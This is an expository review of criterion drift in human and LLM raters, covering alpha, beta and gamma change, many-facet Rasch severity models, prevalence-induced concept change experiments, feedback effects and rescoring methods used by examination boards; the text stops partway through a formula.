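# Criterion drift in rating: whether grading changes the grader's criteria, and whether fixing criteria first prevents it

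## What can change when a rater's standards change

Criterion drift is a change in a rater's standards while they score a series of items. The rater may be a person or a program, and an item may be an examination essay, an employee's work over a year, or an answer written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Raters judge items on criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, and often work from a rubric, a written statement of the criteria and of what each score requires. Examination boards and employers have mostly treated a changing standard as an error to be prevented by better rubrics and training. But developers who grade LLM outputs report that they often cannot state their criteria until they have done some grading, which is harder to call an error. Whether raters should fix their criteria before they begin, and whether doing so works, depends on exactly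 what changes.

Suppose a teacher marks forty essays. She gives the first one 4 out of 5 for its argument, and the last one, which looks much like it, a 3. The last essay may really be weaker. If her standard has changed instead, it may have done so in several ways. She may have raised her threshold, the point on a criterion at which a rater goes from one score to the next, so that she now wants a better argument before she gives a 4. She may have reinterpreted the criterion, so that "argument" now includes an answer to objections, or kept its meaning and given it more weight against style. She may have added a criterion, such as the accuracy of quotations, after reading a dozen essays with invented ones. She may also have dropped a criterion, such as spelling.

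A shift in the threshold raises or lowers scores but leaves the essays in the same order on that criterion. The other changes can reverse the order, so that the rater would prefer one essay at noon and another at five o'clock. Adding a constant to the late scores can correct them if only the threshold has moved, and moved evenly, but if the criteria have changed, someone has to read the essays again.

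### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who studied change in organisations met the same difficulty with questionnaires. Suppose a company trains its managers, and staff rate them higher afterwards than before. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager pointed out in 1976 that this rise could mean three things, which they called alpha, beta and gamma change. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines each with examples. Alpha change is real change in the managers. Beta change is a recalibration of the respondent's scale, so that the same behaviour gets a 2 the first time and a 3 the second. Gamma change is a redefinition of what the staff are rating, as when "peer leadership" means something different to them the second time. A researcher may infer alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

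To separate them, Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson had respondents answer every question twice on each occasion, once for how things are and once for how they would like them to be. Alpha change, such as better management, can alter the first answer but, on their definitions, not the second, so any movement in the ideal ratings comes from the respondent. They then fitted a straight line predicting each person's later ideal ratings from the earlier ones. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that the scale has not changed. A different intercept with the same slope means that every score has shifted by the same amount, and a different slope means that the gaps between scale points have stretched or shrunk. In both cases the researcher can put the earlier ratings of actual conditions through the same equation to make them comparable with the later ones. When earlier and later ideals barely correlate,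 one possible explanation is gamma change, and then Bedeian and colleagues consider the questionnaire doubtful evidence of any real change.

In rating, alpha change corresponds to a true difference between early and late items, and beta change to a moved threshold. Gamma change corresponds to reinterpreting a criterion. It also covers adding, dropping or reweighting criteria, but more loosely, because people answering the questionnaires were redefining one named variable. For example, a rater who starts checking quotations may leave every existing criterion unchanged and change only what "a good essay" means overall.

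Changed standards are easier to detect in raters than in those questionnaire respondents, because an essay stays the same between two scorings, whereas a manager can improve between two surveys. If the teacher scores an essay again without knowing that she has seen it, any difference in the score comes from her. Some of that difference will be ordinary inconsistency, since few people repeat all their scores, so a single changed mark is weak evidence that her standards have changed. Rescored essays whose marks mostly move in one direction are better evidence.

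### A worked example

In this invented example, a rater passes or fails 20 LLM answers to customers' questions. A panel has already labeled each answer concise or wordy and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5, but the rater doesn't see these judgments. At first the rater passes every answer that scored 3 or higher for accuracy and ignores length. Later the rater either raises the threshold to 4, or keeps it at 3 and starts failing wordy answers too.

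| Accuracy level | Answers | Wordy ones among them | Passes at the start | Passes with threshold at 4 | Passes when wordy answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

Either change lowers the pass rate from 80% to 50%, so the average score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) doesn't show which one occurred. Each change fails six answers that used to pass, but only two answers lose their pass under both. The higher threshold fails four concise answers of middling accuracy that the new criterion passes. The new criterion fails four wordy answers at levels 4 and 5, including half of the most accurate answers in the set. A developer using these grades to improve the LLM would work on its factual accuracy if the threshold had risen, and on the length of its answers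 if the criterion had changed.

In practice the supervisor knows even less than this, because raters usually go on to new items. The supervisor sees only that 16 of the first 20 answers passed and 10 of the last 20 did, which could also happen if the later answers were worse. Blind rescoring can settle this by having the rater grade the first 20 answers again, mixed in with the others and with the old marks removed. If 16 pass again, the later answers were worse. If only 10 pass, the rater's standard has changed, and the supervisor can check which answers got a different result. If they all come from the bottom of the old passing range, the rater has probably raised the threshold. If they include some of the best answers, the rater now either considers something besides accuracy or defines accuracy differently.

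Separate scores for each criterion help further to identify what changed. When accuracy is scored separately, the rater with the higher threshold now passes 10 answers on accuracy, while the rater with the new criterion still passes 16 but fails six of those overall. A rater who had reinterpreted accuracy, for example by counting a missing warning as an inaccuracy, would also change the accuracy verdicts, but the changes would not follow the order of the panel's levels. Separate scores distinguish these cases only if the form has a place to record the new complaint. If the only box is "accuracy", a rater who has come to dislike long answers may well mark them down for accuracy, which makes an added criterion look like a reinterpreted one.

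*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organisation ETS, shows that when only some old papers are rescored, the choice of papers can create an apparent drift. In its example, papers score 1 or 2, and every paper has an even chance of either score the second time, whatever it got the first time. If the organisers pick equal numbers of old 1s and 2s, the average does not move. If they pick ten 1s and ninety 2s, it falls by 0.4, and with eighty 1s and twenty 2s it rises by 0.3, although the second scoring works the same way in every case. Donoghue and Sgammato test a remedy that takes all the papers with a given first score and compares their later rescores with the second scores that other papers with that first score received on the first occasion. The invented example with 20 answers avoids this problem because all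 of them are rescored.

### What a severity estimate contains

Examination researchers usually summarise a rater's strictness as severity, a general tendency to score lower than other raters or than a reference. A common way to estimate it is the many-facet Rasch model. Thomas Eckes, of the institute that runs a German test for foreign students, gives the basic form in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009):

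ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives examinee n a score of k on criterion i, Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability of the next score down, and ln is the natural logarithm. θₙ is the examinee's proficiency or, more generally, the quality of the item being rated. βᵢ is the difficulty of scoring high on the criterion, αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to score k. These four parameters are in logits, units of log-odds. The symbols α and β are unrelated to alpha and beta change.

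Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. If the rater's severity rises by one logit, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, so the chance of a 4, given that the score is one of the two, falls from 50% to 27%. The same one-logit shift applies at every step of the scale, on every criterion and to every essay, so a change in severity in this model moves all of a rater's thresholds together. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply the formula to LLMs that rate hate speech, and likewise explain that a more severe model has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

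The formula has no term for a criterion that is missing from the form. Suppose an analyst fits it to the 20 invented answers, with the quality of each answer fixed in advance. The estimate of a rater's severity then depends only on how many answers the rater passes. The rater with the higher threshold and the rater who fails wordy answers both pass ten, so they get the same severity estimate. The difference between them appears in the residuals, the gaps between a rater's actual scores and the model's predictions. The residuals are large when a rater fails an excellent answer but passes a middling one.

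However, a large residual alone is not enough to identify an unlisted criterion. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model separately to ratings of 1,600 news article summaries by eight human raters and by 17 LLM judges, which are LLMs that score items, usually from a prompt containing a rubric. Human and LLM estimates of the summaries' quality correlated at 0.37. The average size of the residuals for each summary on each criterion correlated at only 0.09, so the two groups departed from the model's predictions on largely different cases. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual may come from disagreement among raters, a poor fit of the model or some structure the model leaves out. An unlisted criterion would be one such structure.

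Severity is only one of the habits researchers look for in raters. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers four more, among them randomness, central tendency (keeping to the middle of the scale) and halo (letting one impression colour the scores on every criterion). Eckes notes in the Council of Europe chapter that central tendency and halo show up only indirectly, and that the points on a scale may change their meaning for one rater over time. The basic formula cannot represent change over time because it gives each rater a single αⱼ for the whole job. To study drift, an analyst has to estimate severity separately for each period, and also the steps τₖ if the meaning of a rater's 4 may have changed while that of the 2 did not.

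### Agreement, accuracy and stability

Two raters agree when they give the same item the same score or, in a looser sense, when they rank the items in the same order. A rater is accurate when their scores are close to the target scores that experts have agreed on. A rater is stable when they give the same item the same score at different times. People often report agreement and assume accuracy and stability.

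Close agreement between raters does not establish that their ratings are right. In Eckes's sample of essays by learners of German, Raters 13 and 16 gave identical levels to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the highest rates in the panel. Raters 13 and 03 did so on only 5 of 21, although they ranked the essays in a broadly similar order, and Rater 03 gave the higher level whenever they differed. The statistical model's estimates make Raters 16 and 13 the two most severe of all 18 raters, so their agreement may be due largely to shared harshness. The comparison had no target scores, so it cannot show who was right. Sachdeva and Boudol found high agreement among nine LLMs on whether comments called for violence, but their statistical model's estimates for the response scale were out of order, so a stronger answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment.

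A rater's stability over time can vary independently of agreement with other raters and of accuracy. If a team of markers all relax their standards at the same pace, they will keep agreeing with one another, even though they marked early essays more harshly than late ones. A rater who makes the same mistake every time is stable but inaccurate. A rater whose scores move towards the targets during training becomes more accurate by changing, which is the purpose of the training. Only comparisons over time can reveal drift, and judging whether it made the ratings worse requires a reference outside the rater.

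### Where the terms come from

Psychologists who coded behaviour from observation were writing about "observer drift" by the early 1970s. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code films of mothers and children until they reached 70% agreement with codings the experimenters had prepared. Once the students believed they were collecting real data, agreement with the prepared codings fell by an average of 16%. Some students knew that certain sessions would be checked, and their agreement was higher in those sessions than just before or after. Agreement fell at once and then levelled off, which looks more like the effect of training and supervision ending than of a standard changing gradually as more items are coded. The percentage of matching codes also cannot show whether anyone's thresholds or definitions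 had changed.

In examination scoring, the usual term is "rater drift", which mostly refers to changes in severity. Hoskens and Wilson (2001) used it in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* for changes in raters' severity across five successive periods of essay marking. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) extended the term to changes in raters' accuracy and in how they use the points of the scale.

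Machine-learning researchers also encountered this problem, since they need people to label examples for a program to learn from. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of a category such as spam. These researchers were also concerned about inconsistent labels, but they built tools that help people refine the concept as they label. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine developers, brought the term "criteria drift" into the evaluation of LLMs. The term describes how grading led developers to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. One of the study's examples of reinterpretation is better classed as a moved threshold, because two participants at first failed any output in which one extracted name was not a proper noun,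 and later wanted only most of the names to be proper nouns.

"Rater drift", the older term, covers a change from any cause. An examination board can find it in its records without knowing whether it came from tiredness, a supervisor's feedback or the essays themselves. "Criteria drift", as *Who Validates the Validators?* defines it, is a change in criteria caused by the grading itself. Establishing that cause requires a comparison between people who judge the same item after seeing different ones, not just a record of scores over time.

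## Laboratory experiments on whether earlier items change later ratings

Experimenters can test whether earlier items change later scores by randomly assigning raters to two groups, giving each group different items first, and then having both groups score the same item. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups' scores for that item must come from what they saw before it.

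### Good and poor lectures before an average one

Psychologists who study performance appraisal, the rating of people's work, used this design in the 1980s. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, Murphy, Balzer and colleagues (1985) showed 82 people three videotaped lectures by the same lecturer. Some saw two good lectures and then an average one, while the others saw two poor lectures and then the same average one. Those who had seen the poor lectures rated the average one higher and gave more favourable answers about how often the lecturer had done particular things in it. This is a contrast effect, in which a rating moves away from the earlier items. In an assimilation effect, the rating moves towards them, which might happen if a rater expects someone who has lectured well twice to do so again.

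The timing of a rating also matters. In a second experiment by Murphy, Balzer and colleagues, 71 people watched the same tapes but rated the last one from memory a day later. The contrast effect was then weak and not statistically significant, so distorted memory alone does not explain the first result. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, Murphy, Gannett and colleagues (1986) showed 183 participants the average lecture first, followed by two good or two poor ones. Among those who rated the average lecture after a delay, participants who had seen good lectures after it rated it higher than those who had seen poor ones. The researchers suggest that raters tend to recall behaviour that fits their overall impression of a person. On this evidence, a manager who writes an annual review from memory would blend the year's performances together, while an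 examiner who marks each performance immediately would exaggerate the differences between consecutive ones.

Comparing only two groups cannot show which group's ratings moved. Suppose people who see only an average lecture rate it 4.0 out of 7, people who see poor lectures first rate it 5.0, and people who see good lectures first rate it 4.4. Comparing only the last two groups shows contrast, since the people who saw poor lectures gave the higher rating. But seeing good lectures first also raised the rating, from 4.0 to 4.4, which is assimilation.

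Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, found such a pattern when they added the missing group. Their 123 undergraduates rated an average lecture after two good ones, after two poor ones, or with no others before it, and half of them had already rated it a week earlier. The usual two-group analysis implied contrast, but better comparisons indicated contrast after poor lectures and assimilation after good ones. They also found an effect of the earlier rating and problems with using the good lectures as a manipulation. Kravitz and Balzer recommend against the two-group design. The 1985 experiment therefore establishes that earlier lectures change the rating of a later one, but not that good and poor lectures both produce contrast.

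Bravo and Kravitz (1996) included a comparison group that had first seen a random mixture of performances, and they did find contrast in both directions. Seeing poor performances first raised the ratings of an average one by more than seeing good performances first lowered them. The effect also appeared when raters judged good performances, but not when they judged poor ones. Raters' cognitive ability made no difference, but their beliefs about how much human nature varies did.

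### Similarity, awareness and position

A rating seems to move towards the previous one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast) depending partly on how alike the two items appear. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people scored two gymnasts in a row. Telling them that the gymnasts had the same nationality was enough to produce assimilation, and telling them that the nationalities differed was enough to produce contrast. An examiner might similarly give two essays closer scores because they come from the same school, and give two others more different scores because they come from different schools.

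A rater who notices an influence may also overcorrect for it. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides, after an apparently unrelated task had brought certain character traits to mind. Their judgments moved towards those traits, but moved away from them if the experimenters reminded the students of the earlier task. If raters correct by guesswork in this way, warning them about a bias can lead them into the opposite bias.

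According to *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach, 2014), judges rate good performances less positively and poor ones less negatively when they come early in a series than when they come late. Judges who have not yet seen the range of performances have a reason to save their highest and lowest marks. An average of the early scores could conceal this effect, because the good performances lose marks while the poor ones gain them. A measure of severity might therefore show no change.

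Contrast also affects professionals' ratings. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, randomly assigned 61 clinicians to three groups and found contrast effects in both their scores and their written comments. In records from a British clinical assessment and from interviews at the University of Alberta, Yeates found that candidates tended to score lower when those just before them had scored higher. The average of the three preceding scores predicted a candidate's score better than the most recent score alone, and the relationship explained up to 11% of the variation on some occasions. So examiners seem to compare each candidate with several recent ones, and experience does not prevent this.

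### Dots, faces and research proposals

The lecture experiments changed one or two items before a single target. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens over hundreds of items when what a person is looking for becomes rare. In their basic experiment, Harvard students saw coloured dots one at a time, for half a second each, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The dots came in 100 shades from very purple to very blue, and the experimenters counted the bluer half as targets.

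For one group, half of the dots were blue throughout. The other group's share of blue dots was also half for the first 200 dots, then fell to 40%, 28% and 16% for 50 dots each, and stayed at 6% for the last 650. A student in this second group saw about 100 blue dots among the first 200, but only about 39 among the last 650.

Students in the constant-mix group gave each shade nearly the same answers in the last 200 trials as in the first 200. The other group called mid-range shades blue more often at the end. Because the same shades reappeared among hundreds of others, the experiment works like blind rescoring and shows a change in the students' standard. Levari and colleagues varied the procedure in six further studies, each with its own constant-mix group.

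| Study | Items each person judged | People analysed | Share of targets | Variation | Result when the share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | Basic version | More dots judged blue |
| 2 | 1,000 dots | 39 | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue would become rarer | More dots judged blue |
| 3 | 800 dots | 91 | 50% to 6% | Instruction to be consistent, with or without a bonus | More dots judged blue in every group |
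| 4 | 800 dots | 37 | 50% to 6% | Gradual or sudden fall | More dots judged blue, to a similar extent in both |
| 5 | 1,000 dots | 22 | 6% to 50% | Rise instead of fall | Fewer dots judged blue |
| 6 | 800 faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | "Threat" or "no threat" | More faces judged threatening |
| 7 | 240 proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | "Approve" or "reject" | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The shift reversed in Study 5, which is evidence against the idea that people simply became readier to say "blue" as they got tired or bored.

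Levari and colleagues report the size of the shift as curves and as coefficients in a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a "blue" answer from the dot's colour, the trial number and the group. The main coefficient measures how much more the relation between colour and answer changed over the session in one group than in another. It allows comparisons within an experiment but does not show how many shades changed category. In Study 3, compared with the constant group, the coefficient was 22.0 for students given no special instruction, 27.8 for those told to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again, and 15.3 for those also told that the five most consistent participants would each get $10.

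The bonus was associated with a coefficient about 30% smaller, and the instruction alone with one about 27% larger. Both differences were statistically significant, but they come from one sample of 91 students divided among four groups, and it is hard to see why asking for consistency would backfire. The bonus was also small and uncertain. Study 3 is good evidence that asking people to be consistent isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that nothing would work, because the students had no reference dot to look back at and had to remember where they had set the cutoff.

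The experiment with research proposals comes closest to ordinary rating. The experimenters wrote 381 short descriptions of studies on human volunteers and had online raters score from 1 to 7 whether researchers should be allowed to run each study. They kept 273 on which the raters agreed relatively well. In one ethical proposal, participants list cities they would like to visit. In one ambiguous proposal, they receive a plant as a remedy for itching, but the plant in fact causes itching. Students then acted as ethics reviewers. About 32 of the first 96 proposals were unethical, but only about three of the last 72 were. By then, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, although online raters had scored the later ones no worse than the earlier ones.

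Levari and colleagues regard some of these shifts as sensible and others as mistakes. A shopper can reasonably accept speckled bananas as ripe when there are no yellow ones, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. In grading, a teacher who wants to identify the weakest tenth of a class needs a standard that changes with the class, whereas a developer who wants to know whether a new version of an LLM makes fewer serious errors needs a fixed one. If graders respond to rarer errors as the students responded to rarer unethical proposals, they will start failing answers they used to pass, and the measured improvement will be smaller than the real one.

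### Three explanations of the shift

Levari and colleagues describe their result as an expanding concept, in which the students' idea of "blue" came to include shades it had excluded. People may form a lasting new definition, or they may only answer differently while blue is rare. In all the studies with falling prevalence, the targets stayed rare until the end, so none shows whether the old standard would have returned.

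A second explanation is carry-over from one judgment to the next. Suppose an in-between dot always looks a little bluer after a purple one. When half of the dots are purple, this affects about half of the in-between dots, but when 94% are purple, it affects nearly all of them. The person then calls in-between dots "blue" more often, although their way of judging has not changed. Hampton found two separate kinds of carry-over in judgments of animals and faces: contrast with the preceding picture and assimilation to the preceding answer. Carry-over can also reach further back. In loudness judgments, Holland and Lockhead found assimilation to the last sound and contrast with those two to five places earlier.

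Assimilation to the preceding answer works against the shift, because a person who has just said "not blue" many times tends to say it again. This may be why older adults shifted less than younger ones in both colour and ethical judgments. The computational model in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* attributes part of the difference to older adults' stronger tendency to repeat an answer. Carry-over should also occur when the mix of items is constant, and models fitted to people's answers in that condition have predicted how far they would shift when prevalence changed.

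Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s, gives a third explanation. It holds that people judge an item by its place among the others they have seen, in two respects: how far it lies between the lowest and the highest, and how many of the others lie below it. A common way to write this is:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the judgment, R is the item's position in the range (0 at the bottom, 1 at the top), F is the proportion of items below it, and w is the weight a person gives to the range.

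In an invented example, dots run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), w is 0.75, and a person says "blue" when J is above 0.5. When the dots are evenly spread, R and F are equal, so the threshold is at 50. If the mix changes so that only 6% of dots lie above 50 and the other 94% are spread evenly below, a dot at 41 still has an R of 0.41, but its F rises to about 0.77 because about 77% of dots now lie below it. J is then 0.75 × 0.41 + 0.25 × 0.77, or about 0.5, so the threshold has fallen from 50 to 41. Anyone who follows this rule will now call dots between 41 and 50 blue, however hard they try to be consistent, because they are still applying the same rule.

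The theory also implies that extending the range can cancel the shift. If a few dots far bluer than any before extend the range to about 142, a dot at 50 drops to only 0.35 of the way up. That offsets its higher rank, and the threshold returns to 50. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that Levari tested this idea in 2022 and found that extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, since a lasting new definition of blue should not disappear when some very blue dots appear.

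Range-frequency theory does not explain every result. Albrecht and Spektor point out that in judgments of body size, the shift appeared for women's bodies but not for men's, whereas a rule based only on range and rank should produce it for both. The theory is also hard to distinguish from its rivals. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that range-frequency theory and a model in which each judgment adjusts the threshold for the next predicted the size and timing of the colour shift equally well. When the researchers asked people only how similar the colours looked, without mentioning "blue", the answers still depended on whether 90% of the colours came from one category, so the change is not limited to how people use the word.

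Range-frequency theory and carry-over both imply that a rater's threshold in a grading session depends on the recent mix of items. The threshold will therefore differ between two batches of different quality, even when the rater is fresh, careful and consistent.

### Feedback reverses the direction

The students in these studies never learned whether an answer was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with and without feedback. They analysed data from 51 people who each judged two series of 600 dots online. In each series, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the other 400. In one series, people saw a message after each dot showing whether they had been right, with the midpoint of the colour range separating blue from non-blue. Without the messages, people called more dots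 blue when blue became rare, as in the earlier studies. With the messages, they called fewer dots blue, across the whole range of shades.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Suppose someone misjudges a fifth of the blue dots and a fifth of the purple ones. In the first 200 trials, they make 20 mistakes of each kind and say "blue" 100 times. In the next 400, they miss 8 of the 40 blue dots but wrongly call 72 purple dots blue. If they see their mistakes, they will conclude that they say "blue" too readily. If they don't, they can notice only that they now say "blue" about a quarter of the time instead of half, and they may compensate by saying it more often.

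Researchers in this field use the word "criterion" for the threshold, and they estimate it separately from the ability to tell targets from other items:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of targets a person correctly identifies, F is the proportion of other items they wrongly call targets (a different F from the one in the range-frequency formula), and z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units of the normal curve. d′ measures how well the person tells targets from other items, and c measures their threshold for calling something a target. A person with 80% correct identifications and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. If they become more cautious and the figures fall to 65% and 10%, d′ stays at about 1.7, but c rises to about 0.45. In the dot experiment, feedback and prevalence changed c but had little effect on d′, so people's thresholds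 moved while their ability to distinguish colours stayed about the same.

Feedback therefore corrected one drift by causing another. People who got feedback after every dot still moved away from the experimenters' threshold when the mix changed. Those who did the series with feedback first were still reluctant to say "blue" when the next one began, although half of the dots were blue again. Those who began without feedback had become readier to say "blue", but were roughly back at their original threshold when the second series started. That suggests that the shift Levari and colleagues found is temporary, although the feedback in the second series may have helped to undo it.

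A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 48 people, used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded under the made-up names "Kiki" and "Bouba". Participants first read a definition of each and saw clear examples, which is a simple form of fixing the criteria beforehand. Their thresholds still moved. When Boubas became rare, participants called fewer shapes Boubas if they received feedback and more if they did not, but the increase occurred only if they had not just done the series with feedback. Definitions and clear examples establish which category the extreme shapes belong to, but not where the threshold between the categories lies.

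In tasks closer to professional work, feedback still makes people more cautious about reporting rare targets, but the opposite shift without feedback mostly disappears. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups raised their thresholds if they had feedback, the professionals by less. Without feedback, thresholds (c) fell slightly, from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices who had not yet had feedback and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals, but neither change was statistically significant. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, likewise found only a weak, non-significant reversal in a large online study of skin lesions.

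These results limit how far the dot experiments apply to rating. People seem less inclined to widen a category just because its members have become rare when the category has some basis outside the rater, as with blood cells. Scoring an essay for its argument or an LLM answer for its tone is probably more like judging whether a proposal is ethical, since no laboratory test can settle a borderline case. But nobody has shown this directly by running the same experiment on both kinds of item.

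Experience protects raters only partially. In the first experiment of *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021), 24 professional screeners and 54 other people compared faces with identity cards. Both groups accepted a larger share of the fake cards when 10% of cards were fake than when half were.

Feedback also has this effect when people search images for a hidden target, such as a weapon in a scanned bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became more cautious about reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. Feedback after every trial made the shift larger by almost one standard deviation. Summaries after a block of trials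 made no reliable difference, but the evidence for this comes from a single publication. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weak results went unpublished, so the averages are probably too high.

Albrecht and Spektor obtained a similar result from a small neural network that processes items in sequence. They trained it on correctly labelled numbers, then tested it with one category made rare. The network leaned towards the common category and identified only 61% of the rare items. They take this to suggest that simple learning from a sequence does not produce the human shift. But the network learned from correct answers, so it is more comparable to people who get feedback, who also lean towards the common category.

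Training raters with correct scores on mostly poor practice essays could therefore have the side effect of teaching them to expect poor essays. Wolfe's results are consistent with this. After a series with feedback, people were more cautious about reporting targets if targets had been rare in it, and readier to report them if targets had been common.

### A moved threshold or a new criterion

The dots vary only in color, from purple to blue, and participants can give only two answers. The experiment can show that participants moved the dividing line between the colors, but not that they started judging the dots by something else, because size, position and background stayed the same. In this task, the concept change that Levari and colleagues describe is a change of threshold. The faces vary in more ways, but the experimenters made them by blending threatening faces into unthreatening ones,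 so all their features changed together.

In the research proposal experiment, participants may have adopted a new criterion. A student might begin by rejecting only proposals that could injure or disgust someone and later start to object to deception as well. Without having become stricter about harm, the student would then reject the proposal involving the plant that causes itching because the experimenters lied about it. Either change produces more rejections among the ambiguous proposals, and the analysis cannot distinguish them because it places every proposal on a single scale, the average score from the online raters. Someone could distinguish them by coding the proposals for deception, physical harm and embarrassment and checking whether the newly rejected ones had one of these in common. This would not need a new experiment, because Levari and colleagues have published their materials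 and data.

Participants in the lecture studies gave more than one answer, but the questions were also fixed in advance. Those who had seen poor lectures reported better behaviour in the average lecture. They may have noticed different things or applied a word such as "often" more generously.

Written comments are more open, but the contrast that Yeates and colleagues found in clinicians' comments could still arise without any new criterion. A clinician might discuss the same skills in a harsher tone after watching an excellent trainee. In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates (2018) asked whether an earlier performance shifts the assessor's internal scale, as range-frequency theory predicts, or changes which aspects of the next performance stand out. For example, a trainee who never washes their hands might lead an assessor to check hand-washing in everyone who follows.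 Gingerich and colleagues note that the two possibilities call for different remedies. A reference performance might correct a shifted scale, but it would not help an assessor decide whether hand-washing should count.

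## Scoring records from examinations and classroom observation

Examination boards hold records of the scores trained raters gave over days, months or years of ordinary work. These records can show how far raters' standards move outside the laboratory, but they don't come from controlled experiments, so researchers have to separate changes in the raters from changes in the people they rate.

### Separating the raters from the papers

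The simplest protection is to hand out papers from the same examination at random. Each rater's daily pile then has about the same average quality, so a rater whose scores keep falling has probably become stricter. This does not help with comparisons between years, because different students sit the examination, or with live classroom visits, because a teacher may have improved between October and May. Video solves the problem for classroom visits, because a rater can score October's lesson in May.

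Another approach is to control for other measures of each examinee's ability. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) summarises a study of a clinical skills assessment in which McKinley and Boulet (2004) controlled for two such measures. Even some of the raters they had picked out as stable drifted significantly over three months.

Boards can also monitor scoring by having raters score papers that someone else has scored. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes three ways to do this: check papers, blind second readings, and papers from earlier administrations. Check papers with target scores show how far a rater is from the experts' standard. A blind second reading shows whether two raters differ, so it misses any drift they share. Papers from an earlier administration show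 whether this year's raters would have given last year's students the same scores.

In trend scoring, testing organisations rescore old papers. Suppose last year's essays averaged 3.4 and this year's average 3.0. This year's raters also score a representative sample of last year's essays, mixed in with the new ones, and give them an average of 3.1. The old essays have not changed, so about 0.3 of the 0.4-point drop comes from the raters and 0.1 from the students.

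The sample of rescored papers is often not representative, which can create an apparent drift, as in the small example from Donoghue and Sgammato. Boards may rescore extra papers from rare score categories. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the national survey of what American pupils know, does this partly to have enough examples to diagnose and correct mistakes in applying the rubric. But if most papers get high scores, a paper with a low score is more likely to have been scored too low by chance, and such a paper tends to score higher the second time. A sample with too many low-scoring papers will therefore make the new raters look lenient.

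Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of sample size, scoring scale and rater behaviour, repeating each 1,000 times. When raters had not changed, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms if the sample contained equal numbers of papers from each score category. It worked properly only when the sample matched the original distribution of scores. An alternative test, which compares papers that started with the same score, kept false alarms to about 1 or 2% on average with every sampling plan. Its best version detected 79% of real changes on average, but it often missed small changes in samples of 50 papers. The method requires second scores from the first occasion, so a board has to plan for it a year ahead. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a board may have to drop the question from the later test if drift is extreme.

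### Letting severity vary over time

*Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes an extension of the Rasch model that lets a rater's severity fluctuate at random. The extension models inconsistency, but drift usually has a direction, so researchers who study drift divide the scoring into periods such as hours, days or sessions.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, compares several ways to do this. The simplest adds one term for each period, shared by all raters, which shows whether raters became stricter on average but not which ones did. A more detailed model gives each rater a separate severity in each period. For a test with one question, it is:

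ln(Pⱼᵣₜₖ / Pⱼᵣₜ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = 1.7 × (θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₖ)

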